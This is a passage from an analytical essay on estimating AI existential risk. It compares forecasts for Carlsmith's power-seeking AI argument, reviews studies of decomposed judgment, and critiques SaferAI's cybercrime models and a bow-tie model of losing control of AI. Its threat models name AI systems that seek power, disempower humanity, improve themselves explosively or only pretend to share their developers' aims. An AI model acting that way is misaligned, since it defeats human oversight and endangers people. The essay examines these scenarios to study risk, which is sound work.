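| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. Most of that range comes from David Thorstad's figures for the third and fifth premises. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's 40 per cent for both, his total would be 0.7 per cent, close to Leopold Aschenbrenner's and Ben Garfinkel's.

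Leaving Thorstad and Soares aside, four reviewers came out above Carlsmith and five below. Their average answers show where the two groups differ.

| Premise | Average of the four higher reviewers | Average of the five lower reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 71% | 42% |
| 2. Incentives | 74% | 74% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 71% | 43% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failure | 81% | 52% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 72% | 53% |
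| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 69% |

The premise about incentives contributes nothing to the gap. The other five premises all contribute, and although the averages differ by at most a factor of 1.7 on each, these differences multiply to a factor of eight. Moderate disagreements about individual premises can therefore produce totals that look irreconcilable.

The averages don't show how much reviewers' reasons for a low total can differ. David Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both put the total at 2 per cent. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070, but thinks that if the first three premises hold, a trillion-dollar failure is almost certain. The anonymous reviewer thinks the systems will very likely be possible but expects people to prevent the failures. If each adopted Carlsmith's figure for the premise they doubt most, Wallace's total would rise to 11 per cent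 and the anonymous reviewer's to 15 per cent. Although both gave 2 per cent, they would probably support different policies, since faster progress in AI should alarm Wallace much more.

The reviewers may agree about incentives less than they appear to. Four gave exactly Carlsmith's 80 per cent, and anyone reviewing the report would have had his figures to start from. Rohin Shah, who writes in the Alignment Newsletter, entered his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he later thought should be about 4. His result is more independent than most in the table, although he used the same premises.

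Kokotajlo's estimates for the six premises multiply to 44 per cent, but he gave 65 per cent overall, so the premises account for about two-thirds of the risk he believes in. The reviewers didn't have to derive their overall figure from the premises, and Kokotajlo was one of those who raised the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Soares and the conditions for survival

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares uses the three-premise version.

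| Premise in the short version | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares thinks even 77 per cent is too low, because some disasters would not meet all three conditions and because he suspects he is still partly committing the multiple-stage fallacy. To test this, he quickly put figures on the original six premises and got 69 per cent, so regrouping them raised his estimate by eight points. The rest of the difference from Carlsmith's 5 per cent comes from the two men's different beliefs about AI and people.

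On the second premise in the short version, Soares expects alignment to be too hard to finish in the time between the first team's success and somebody else's reckless deployment, though not harder than any problem humanity has faced. He also doubts that an unsafe system needs to look very attractive, since developers under pressure will talk themselves into using one with visible faults. Carlsmith expects years of work with increasingly capable systems, during which researchers learn from failures in limited settings.

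On the third, Soares points to the coronavirus, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics. He predicted that governments would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but mentioned the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares also expects few warnings because he thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he had been considering changing his fifth premise for a similar reason.

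Soares separately objects to the form of the argument. Carlsmith's argument leads to catastrophe only if all its premises are true, so one false premise is enough for survival. People who give middling probabilities will therefore find catastrophe unlikely however the questions are worded, including in the positive version.

Soares would also have people list what *survival* requires, as he did when he later argued that ruin is likely. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to sound reasonable might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers, but uses them to show that the same cautious person could assign 5 per cent to catastrophe using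 one list and 22.5 per cent to survival using the other, and would then have to explain what happens in the remaining 72.5 per cent of futures.

Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold. For instance, a research community that isn't especially competent could still solve an easy problem. The estimated chance of survival depends heavily on how often such futures end well. If futures that lack at least one condition end well half the time, the chance is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61 per cent. To reach Carlsmith's 95 per cent, they would have to end well about 94 per cent of the time. The share that end well is implicitly zero in Soares's list and close to one in Carlsmith's total, and neither list includes a question about it.

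Carlsmith also argues that some claims really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thinks people should divide an argument where its real uncertainties lie, and make any hidden cause that links several premises a premise itself. He suggested a sudden jump in AI capabilities and general incompetence in government as candidates. This seems a better response to Soares than defending either list, but it would have required different premises from the ones everybody had already assigned probabilities to.

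### What the superforecasters said

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have them review the report. Twenty-one superforecasters, including ten the company classed as AI experts, first worked alone, and Good Judgment collected their answers in September 2022. It then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other, and other superforecasters joined in. A final round followed in May 2023. The survey also included a warning about the multiple-stage fallacy and a question about whether each person's product differed from the figure they would have given directly.

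| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 (median) | Superforecasters, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
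| Overall, as stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The final panel of superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 21 per cent. It gave the last three a combined probability of 0.5 per cent, compared with his 25 per cent. The panel thus considered the dangerous situation twice as likely as he did, but thought it about fifty times less likely to end in catastrophe. Its figures still imply a 10 per cent chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070.

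Part of the difference comes from the sixth premise, which asks whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that largely as a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record carries little authority. Replacing the panel's estimate for this premise with his 95 per cent would raise the product of the panel's estimates from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.

The two bottom rows of the table also move in opposite directions between the rounds, with the product of the medians falling from 0.9 to 0.2 per cent and the stated overall figure rising from 0.3 to 1 per cent. This doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the product of a group's medians needn't equal its median overall figure, and the group's membership had changed. Some individuals' answers are harder to defend. One AI expert gave six figures that multiply to less than 0.01 per cent, but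 an overall figure of 5 per cent.

Good Judgment asked the superforecasters further questions that avoided the six premises. They gave a 40 per cent chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6 per cent chance that losing control of it would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 per cent, more than twice the 1 per cent they gave for Carlsmith's argument.

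That gap is only suggestive. The second estimate allows another 130 years and covers any loss of control, whether or not the AI seeks power, so it ought to be higher. But it starts from AGI, which the superforecasters thought half as likely by 2070 as the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. A forecaster could consistently hold both views. To measure the effect of the six premises, Good Judgment would have had to ask about the same event and date in both forms.

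Carlsmith changed his view only slightly after the exercise. Most of the written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions that take decades to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives some support to that caution. On 38 short-term questions from a separate tournament, superforecasters and subject experts performed equally well overall. Successful forecasters don't all agree about AI either. In 2022 Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, estimated a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, with individual answers ranging from 3 to 91.5 per cent.

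The six premises do show where Soares and the superforecasters disagree. His combined probability for the first three is 77 per cent and theirs is 42, less than a factor of two apart. For the fourth and fifth together, his is 90 per cent and theirs is just over 1. They disagree mainly about whether people would prevent or contain the failures of dangerous systems, and the premises contain no evidence on that. A trillion-dollar failure that people contained would be strong evidence for the superforecasters' view, but Soares doubts that one would happen before the catastrophe.

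## Whether judging the parts beats judging the whole

Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a lower estimate when they worked through Carlsmith's six premises than when they answered a more direct question. Nobody will know for decades which estimate was closer. Psychologists can compare the two methods only on questions with known answers, such as how much tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Splitting these questions into parts has mostly helped people who had almost no idea of the answer, and has often made estimates less accurate for people who had some idea.

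### When errors cancel

People who judge the same probability twice rarely give the same figure. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) treats this inconsistency as random error. It derives a formula for the error in a decomposed estimate from the characteristics of its parts, and compares that error with the error in a direct estimate.

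A small example gives the idea. An analyst wants the chance that a gang will attack a hospital this year, which depends on whether the police arrest the gang's leader. She gives the arrest a chance of 0.5, and an attack a chance of 0.2 after an arrest and 0.6 otherwise. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Suppose that every figure she gives, including any direct answer, is typically off by 10 percentage points, and that the errors are independent. The typical error in the combined figure is then roughly:

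10 × √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.4²) ≈ 8 points

The two 0.5s are the weights on her two conditional figures. The 0.4 is the gap between those figures, and it determines how much a mistake about the arrest matters. If the chances of an attack were 0.05 after an arrest and 0.85 otherwise, the gap would be 0.8 and the typical error would be about 11 points, so she would do better to answer directly.

A condition that matters this much may also make the conditional questions easier to answer. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) treats both the informativeness of the decomposition and the precision of the estimates as key parameters. If knowing about the arrest halved the errors in her two conditional figures, the combined error would fall from 11 points to about 9, and splitting the question would then be more accurate than judging it whole.

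None of this corrects a bias that the parts share or a faulty rule for combining them. If the analyst overrates the gang and puts both conditional figures 10 points too high, their average is also 10 points too high. The hospital's fault tree omitted the remote-access server and gave 4 per cent instead of 6, although every input was correct.

Threat models mostly multiply their estimates, so errors in the parts affect the result more than they would in an average. The weights in an average add up to one, which shrinks each error, whereas in a product each relative error passes through in full. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that if two factors are both 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high. With five such factors, the product is about two and a half times the true value. If the five errors are independent and can go either way,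 some cancel, but the product is still typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Splitting the question into five is worthwhile only if a direct answer would be further off than that.

MacGregor and Armstrong expect decomposition to work when the whole is hard to estimate, people know the parts better than the whole, and the errors in the parts don't tend strongly in the same direction.

### Polaroid film and sugarless gum

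Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested decomposition on 151 students at the Wharton School. A random half of each class answered questions directly, and the other half estimated parts that the researchers then combined. For instance, to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970, a student in the second half gave the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each owner used, and the share of the film that was colour.

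The researchers measured error as a ratio. If the true answer is 10, answers of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of 5. The table gives the median error for each group of students that answered the question.

| Question (and true answer) | Asked directly | Asked in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the US (57 million) | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts in a year (2.69 million) | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
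| Packs of Polaroid colour film (51 million) | 21.1, 10.2, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco (1.8 billion) | 103.2, 18.0, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a contest (66.5 million) | 831.3, 351.0 | 147.8, 184.7 |

Estimating in parts gave significantly better results in nine of the 13 comparisons and worse results in one. It also prevented many of the largest errors. On tobacco, 64 per cent of direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of those built from parts. The method made hardly any difference when students estimated the number of families, which they could already do well.

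The postcards came from a contest in which a radio station and a chewing-gum company asked Philadelphia high schools to send in cards with "Carefree Sugarless Gum" handwritten on them. The students estimating the total had no idea how many to expect. Splitting the question reduced the median error in one group from a factor of 831 to 148, which is still too large for the estimate to be useful. Decomposed estimates of AI risk may also be better than nothing, as their defenders say, but they could still be too inaccurate to use.

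The design also favoured decomposition. The people who wrote the sub-questions didn't know the answers, but they deliberately chose parts with good general information available and relied heavily on percentages, which can't exceed 100. In a side test, 11 students who split two problems themselves did worse than 11 who were given a ready-made split, though with so few students the difference could be due to chance.

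### Questions that got worse

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that the method worked mainly for very large numbers that people have no feel for. They had an example in the 1975 study, whose published version wrongly gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion. None of its three authors noticed the error, and later papers repeated the figure without questioning it.

In six problems from a 1988 study, the true answer had more than seven digits and people's answers varied widely. Direct answers to these problems were off by a factor of about 99, while answers built from parts were off by a factor of 3. In five problems with smaller numbers and more agreement, direct answers were better, off by a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for answers built from parts.

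They then recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and assigned them at random to the direct or the decomposed version of ten new problems.

| Quantity | Average error, asked directly | Average error, asked in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 20 | 16 |
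| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition helped with five of the first six, whose true answers have at least seven digits. It hurt with three of the other four, whose true answers have at most four digits. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a typical improvement of about fourfold. For the shoes and the trousers, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

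The most instructive case where judging the parts failed was estimating the number of Argentine immigrants. The true number was 2,800 a year, and people who guessed it directly were off by a factor of about 5. People who estimated the parts disagreed about each part as much as others disagreed about the whole, so they multiplied several wild guesses instead of making one. MacGregor and Armstrong add that the errors weren't independent.

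Models of AI risk only partly meet these conditions. The amount of money that criminals will extort next year with the help of AI is large and very uncertain, and decomposition worked best for numbers of that kind. But a student estimating the consumption of Polaroid film could start from the population of the United States, which she roughly knew. A modeller estimating future attacks knows none of the parts that well, and if the number of gangs is as hard to estimate as the total damage, the problem resembles the one about Argentine immigrants. MacGregor and Armstrong also expected people to overestimate small probabilities, such as one in 10 million, when asked for them directly, but all their extreme problems had large answers.

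### Averages and chains

The best evidence on probabilities comes from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996). In two experiments, graduate business students gave probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event, as the analyst did with the arrest. The researchers repeated the questionnaire to check consistency, and measured accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule, in which the penalty is the square of the gap between the probability and the truth. For a false statement, a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.81, and a probability of 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.36.

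The decomposed answers were more consistent and more accurate. Kleinmuntz and his co-authors say this is because combining the parts reduced random error and made people less likely to end up with overly extreme probabilities.

Both reasons depend on averaging. A weighted average always falls between its parts, so it moderates overconfident estimates, whereas multiplying a long chain of probabilities pushes the answer towards zero. The students' success therefore supports asking how likely an attack is if the police arrest the leader and how likely it is if they don't. It gives much less support to multiplying the probabilities of seven stages of an attack, or of Carlsmith's six premises. To get the proven benefit, an analyst could ask for the chance of catastrophe if alignment turns out to be easy and if it turns out to be hard, then average the two answers, weighted by how likely each case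 is.

### Nine experts and a ransomware gang

SaferAI's study had specialists, not students, judge the parts of an AI risk model. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine scenarios, in which a moderately capable gang attacks a small company with ransomware, stealing its data as well as locking it.

The model has ten inputs, and the experts estimated each one at five levels of AI capability, so each expert made 50 estimates. Each level was represented by the hardest test task that the AI could complete. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between those values, and their reasons. After the first round, they discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered again. Murray and colleagues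 say this process takes weeks or months, which is why they used it for only one scenario.

They had no true answers to compare the estimates with, so they checked whether each expert's stated uncertainty fit how far their best guess was from the group's. They reasoned that an expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's ought to give a wide range, while one close to the rest can give a narrow one. For each expert, they calculated a rank correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. A score of 1 means the expert's ranges always widened as the distance grew, and 0 means no relationship. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

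A low score isn't proof of a bad forecaster. An expert who knows something the other eight don't should be both far from the group and confident, and would score badly for it. Murray and colleagues say as much, noting that all the experts may be far from the truth. But the scores do undermine any reading of the ranges as if they all meant the same thing. When one expert's range follows her disagreement with her colleagues closely and another's hardly at all, the same width on paper may stand for quite different degrees of doubt. Jackson and colleagues, writing in 2026 with several SaferAI staff among the authors, still list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as a challenge for models of this kind. (Well-calibrated means, for example, that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.)

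Some individual answers were odd. One expert set an input at a third of its baseline, the value without AI, which implies that criminals would do worse with AI's help. Murray and colleagues think this expert may have ignored the baseline. Because the inputs are multiplied together, an answer like that cuts the expert's total to a third of what repeating the baseline would have given. Another expert gave the same answer at all five levels of AI capability.

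These slips suggest that the experts' concentration lapsed over 50 questions, but they also show one advantage of asking for parts. A modeller can spot an impossible value in a table of inputs and ask about it. If an expert had misread the baseline and given only a single figure for the total damage, the modeller might not have noticed the mistake.

The experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the probability of success at each stage. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be only because probabilities can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. SaferAI split only the probability of success, where the experts disagreed least, and asked for each quantity as a single figure. MacGregor and Armstrong's results suggest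 that splitting helps most with large, disputed quantities, provided that someone can find parts that experts know more about.

### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. The modellers wrote five personas of cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and had the AI answer as each of them. They gave it the baseline value, then asked it to consider the steps needed to complete the test task, what an AI able to complete it could contribute to an attack, and how sure it could be of its answer. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

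Murray and colleagues tested the simulated experts by running them on the ransomware scenario too. Their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. The human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

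Multiplication easily accounts for a gap of that size. If two quantities are each 70 per cent lower, their product falls to 9 per cent of its former value. Even the close agreement on probabilities is less reassuring when the probabilities are multiplied together, because small differences compound. If one set of answers is 6 per cent lower at each of a model's seven stages, the overall probability of success is 35 per cent lower.

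People and an AI can agree and both be wrong. Both received the same baseline values, so if each adjusts them only modestly, their estimates will be close. The AI has also learned from what people have written about cybersecurity, so it may share experts' mistakes. If the human experts overestimate how much AI helps attackers, a simulated panel that matches them is wrong too, and one that gives lower estimates may be closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues, however, warn that their simulated totals may be systematically too low.

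The five personas varied less among themselves than the nine humans did. That could be real agreement, but all five were the same AI, so they offer less protection against individual error than five people would. For some inputs, the personas were also inconsistent, estimating that attackers would get less help from an AI that could do a harder task, although the instructions said it could do all the easier ones too. The human experts' totals rose steadily with difficulty, but Murray and colleagues point out that the humans saw all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give rising answers.

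A newer AI might do better on all these counts. Modellers could test this by asking it to predict the results of attacks that happened after its training ended and whose results are known. Comparing its answers with those of another panel of people would show only whether they had become more like the panel's.

### Asking for the total

In 2026 Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether SaferAI should ask about the parts at all. He suggested showing experts a new AI system, telling them everything known about what it can do, and asking them for the median annual damage. He guessed this would give a better estimate than multiplying attackers, attempts, stage probabilities and losses. Jakub Kryś, one of SaferAI's modellers, defended asking about the parts.

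Kryś reported that experts in the workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and that groups reached consensus on them more readily. He also cited older studies, including the one by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, as evidence that more detailed questions produce better answers, but said they might not apply to SaferAI's kind of model. His caution was justified, because the business students were averaging over a related event, while SaferAI multiplies a chain of estimates. The ease the experts reported is also weak evidence of better answers, because a question can feel easy when it leaves out whatever makes the subject hard.

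Roger thought easier agreement among experts was a bad reason to choose narrow questions. If experts agree about the parts but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and the modeller has decided that for them.

His point holds as a matter of logic, since two people who accept the same inputs and the same formula have to accept the same total. In an invented example, 100 gangs cause $30 million of damage a year, and 3 per cent of their attempts succeed. Two experts agree that AI will raise the success rate to 6 per cent, and neither changes the other figures. The model now gives $60 million, apparently by consensus, but neither expert believes that figure. One expects the easy profits to attract another 100 gangs, which would make it $120 million. The other expects companies to improve their defences until only 4 per cent of attempts succeed, which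 would make it $40 million.

How often this happens depends on how the questions are worded. SaferAI asks about the number of attackers at each level of AI capability, so the first expert could have included the new gangs in her answer if she had thought of them. The second expert could not have included her view, because the model assumes that defenders don't react. SaferAI's experts were far from a consensus on the quantities, so much of their disagreement was already visible.

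Kryś also suggested that experts may disagree about totals because a broad question lets them picture different attacks, so their answers can differ even when they agree on the facts. Narrow questions make everyone consider the same scenario, so any remaining disagreement is about the estimates. He granted that someone might want the variety, because experts who imagine the future differently may together cover more possibilities. He said SaferAI had not tested this.

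A modeller can easily tell which of the two explanations applies by showing each expert the total that his answers imply and asking whether he accepts it. If he says "yes, for that attack, but I was thinking of attacks on hospitals", he has confirmed Kryś's explanation. If he says "no, because there would be twice as many gangs by then", he has confirmed Roger's and told the modeller what to add to the model.

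Roger's larger argument was about what he called crucial considerations, any of which could change the total several times over. His examples included attackers putting in more effort as attacks become more profitable, defenders using AI to find and fix their own weaknesses, governments stepping in once losses become alarming, and kinds of attack that are impossible without AI. An expert who answers the broad question can take all of these into account, whereas a fixed formula includes only those that somebody has built in. Kryś agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static. He said statistical methods could link the inputs, but the links would also have to be estimated, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

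Neither of them knows whether experts who *can* take such things into account actually do. The students with the shortened car tree could have allowed for ignition faults under "all other problems", but mostly didn't. Kryś wasn't confident that a broad question would capture these reactions any better. Roger's approach looks strongest where experts have a reliable figure for last year's damage. Then they only have to judge whether it will double or triple, and people in the older experiments estimated numbers of that size better directly than in parts. Where nobody knows last year's damage, a direct answer could be as wild as the guesses about tobacco.

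Roger also objected that experts can learn little about a new AI system from test scores. Kryś conceded that this was probably the main limitation, and that some experts had called the test tasks irrelevant to the stages they were judging. But this objection is about the evidence experts receive, and SaferAI could give them a full description of the system while still asking about each stage. Roger expected that asking directly about the whole would work better even then.

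Kryś's best argument for judging the parts is that it can show where the risk comes from as well as how large it is. SaferAI wants both so that defenders can decide what to fix and evaluators can decide what to test. A single figure for total damage doesn't show whether to spend money on staff training or on backups, however accurate it is. Roger favoured having experts explain their forecasts, with rough models if they liked, so that others could check the reasoning. He objected to deriving the answer mechanically from the parts. The two positions are partly compatible, but the value of a breakdown depends on the model behind it. If the formula leaves out the defenders' reaction, it will overstate the benefit of any precaution they would have taken anyway.

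Neither cited a test of the two methods on AI risk. Kryś said SaferAI would like to use both and check the detailed estimates against the broad ones, but had lacked the time and the money to pay enough experts. A fair test would be possible for ransomware: a modeller could randomly assign experts to one form of the question or the other, give everyone the same information, and compare both sets of answers with the losses recorded a year later. Nine people would be too few, since even the 1975 groups had about 25 students per version. Many attacks also go unreported, so the recorded losses would be incomplete. Loss of control over AI has no yearly losses to record, and Kryś said SaferAI was taking a much more qualitative approach there.

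## Monte Carlo simulation and dependence between inputs

Experts who estimate the parts of a risk model usually give a range for each part as well as a best guess. A modeller who multiplies only the best guesses discards the ranges. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, uses the ranges but gives limits that are usually too far apart to be useful. Most modellers instead use Monte Carlo simulation, which SaferAI applied in five steps to its four factors of cybercrime.

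1. Fit a distribution, a curve showing how likely each value is, to each input. Murray and colleagues fitted one to each expert's best guess and range, treating the best guess as the single most likely value.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution. An invented draw might be 80 gangs, 25 attempts each, a 4 per cent success rate and $300,000 of damage per success.
3. Combine the values using the model's formula. Here the loss is $24 million.
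4. Repeat thousands of times. The next draw might be 140 gangs, 15 attempts, 2 per cent and $1.2 million, for a loss of about $50 million.
5. Sort the results and read off the spread. With 10,000 results, cutting off the lowest 500 and the highest 500 leaves a 90 per cent interval, and the average of all 10,000 is the expected loss.

More draws make the simulated average more stable, but they don't reduce uncertainty about the inputs, such as how many gangs there are. If the simulated losses have a standard deviation of $40 million, their average over 100 draws will typically be about $4 million away from the average over infinitely many draws. With 10,000 draws, the typical gap is $400,000, and further draws would shrink it as far as the modeller likes.

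### What independence does

Drawing each input separately assumes that the inputs are independent. A high draw for one input then usually comes with low or middling draws for the others, so the errors partly cancel. But if a better AI system both attracts more gangs and makes their attacks more successful, high values for those two inputs will tend to occur together.

Suppose a model multiplies five quantities, and each is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let each logarithm have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that each quantity has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.44 and 2.3 times its median. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the five logarithms, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

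Var(X₁ + … + X₅) = the sum of the five variances + 2 × the sum of the covariances of all pairs

The covariance of two quantities measures how much they move together, and it is zero if they are independent. Here it equals 0.25 times their correlation. Five inputs make ten pairs, so if every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance is 1.25 + 5ρ.

| Correlation between each pair of logarithms | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Mean, as a multiple of the median |
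|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 6.5 |
| 1 (perfectly correlated) | 61 | 23 |

With the same expert ranges and a median loss of $10 million, the expected loss is $19 million if the inputs are independent and about $230 million if they are perfectly correlated.

The problem gets worse as models grow, because ten inputs make 45 pairs. With five inputs like these, a correlation of 0.25 between every pair is enough to double the variance, and with ten, 0.11 is enough. Few experts could tell a correlation of 0.11 from none.

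Modellers can build in dependence with a copula, a function that joins the experts' separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. The modeller adds only an estimate of how strongly the inputs move together. The best argument for doing so is that assuming zero correlation is also a guess, and often a worse one than a rough positive number.

The main argument against modelling dependence between inputs is that somebody has to supply the correlations, usually without data. The correlations must also be consistent with each other. If A moves closely with B, and B with C, then A and C can't move in opposite directions. The most common type of copula, the Gaussian, has a further weakness for work on catastrophes, because the link it creates between two inputs fades as their values become more extreme.

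A modeller who knows why the inputs move together often doesn't need a copula. In the hospital attack with a hidden cause, the state of the defences linked all five steps, so a simulation can sample that state first and then sample the steps given that state. If the cause is unknown, the modeller can run the model once with no correlation and once with a strong one, which at least shows whether the decision depends on the correlation.

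### A narrow interval for loss of control

A bow-tie model puts one unwanted event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. One such model, from 2026, estimates a 12.8 per cent chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90 per cent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 per cent. Although this event has never happened, the interval is narrower than the margin of error on an opinion poll of 1,000 people.

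The left side has six threats, such as an AI system that improves itself explosively or one that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that may fail. For explosive self-improvement, the most likely values are a starting probability of 0.15 and failure probabilities of 0.6 for containment, 0.4 for limits on computing power and 0.45 for alignment techniques. Multiplying these four values gives a probability of 1.6 per cent. The model does the same for the other threats and adds the six results.

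The interval is narrow partly because the input ranges are narrow. Every barrier's failure probability can vary by exactly ten percentage points either way. According to the notes on the inputs, in many cases no source gives the range, and the modellers inferred it from general remarks about, say, how often AI systems might escape containment. In one expert survey they cite, estimates of the probability of losing control ranged from 10 to 80 per cent.

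The larger reason the interval is narrow is that the simulation draws each of the 23 inputs on the left side independently. In almost every run, some barriers are stronger than expected and others weaker, so the total changes little. Calculating directly from the published ranges, with all 23 inputs independent, gives an interval of about 11 to 15 per cent, close to the reported one. If the inputs rose and fell together, the same ranges would give about 6 to 23 per cent.

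Neither extreme is realistic, but some of the inputs should clearly vary together. Alignment techniques appear as a barrier against three of the six threats, and limits on computing power appear against a different but overlapping set of three. When each input is drawn separately, alignment techniques can be unusually reliable against one threat and unusually unreliable against another in the same simulated future. The modellers' sensitivity test also suggests that the interval should be wider. When they moved just the six starting probabilities together from their lowest values to their highest, the result rose from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent.

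With 1,000 runs, the sampling noise in the average is only about 0.04 of a percentage point, so the number of runs isn't the problem. The narrow interval, which the modellers describe as a sign of consistency, shows only that the model is consistent with its own assumptions.

The interval of 11.3 to 14.4 per cent also leaves out common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several barriers at once. This dependence between events changes the central estimate as well as the spread. If the failure of the strongest barrier on each path always brought down the others, the most likely inputs would give 38 per cent instead of 12. The modellers list independence among their assumptions and say that it may lead them to underestimate correlated failures.

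The right side of the diagram has a different fault. The model's expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale is already multiplied by the chance of losing control, but the modellers take it to mean that the harm would probably be modest even if humans did lose control. Without that factor, the same inputs give about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can happen together.

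### Shuffling 42 people's answers

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates used simulation to argue that the risk is probably much lower than most people who study it believe. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Bates based the six questions on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that someone invents AGI and excluded catastrophes that people cause on purpose. The average answers multiply to 18.7 per cent.

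Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, the simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second and so on, and multiplied the six answers. About half the forecasts were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 was 50 per cent or higher. The headline figure, a kind of average of all 5,000, was 1.6 per cent.

The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy had ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising. Bates saw the same pattern in AI risk. One low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it, because no probability exceeds 1.

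That is true of a typical artificial forecast, but not of their mean. For any two uncertain quantities:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

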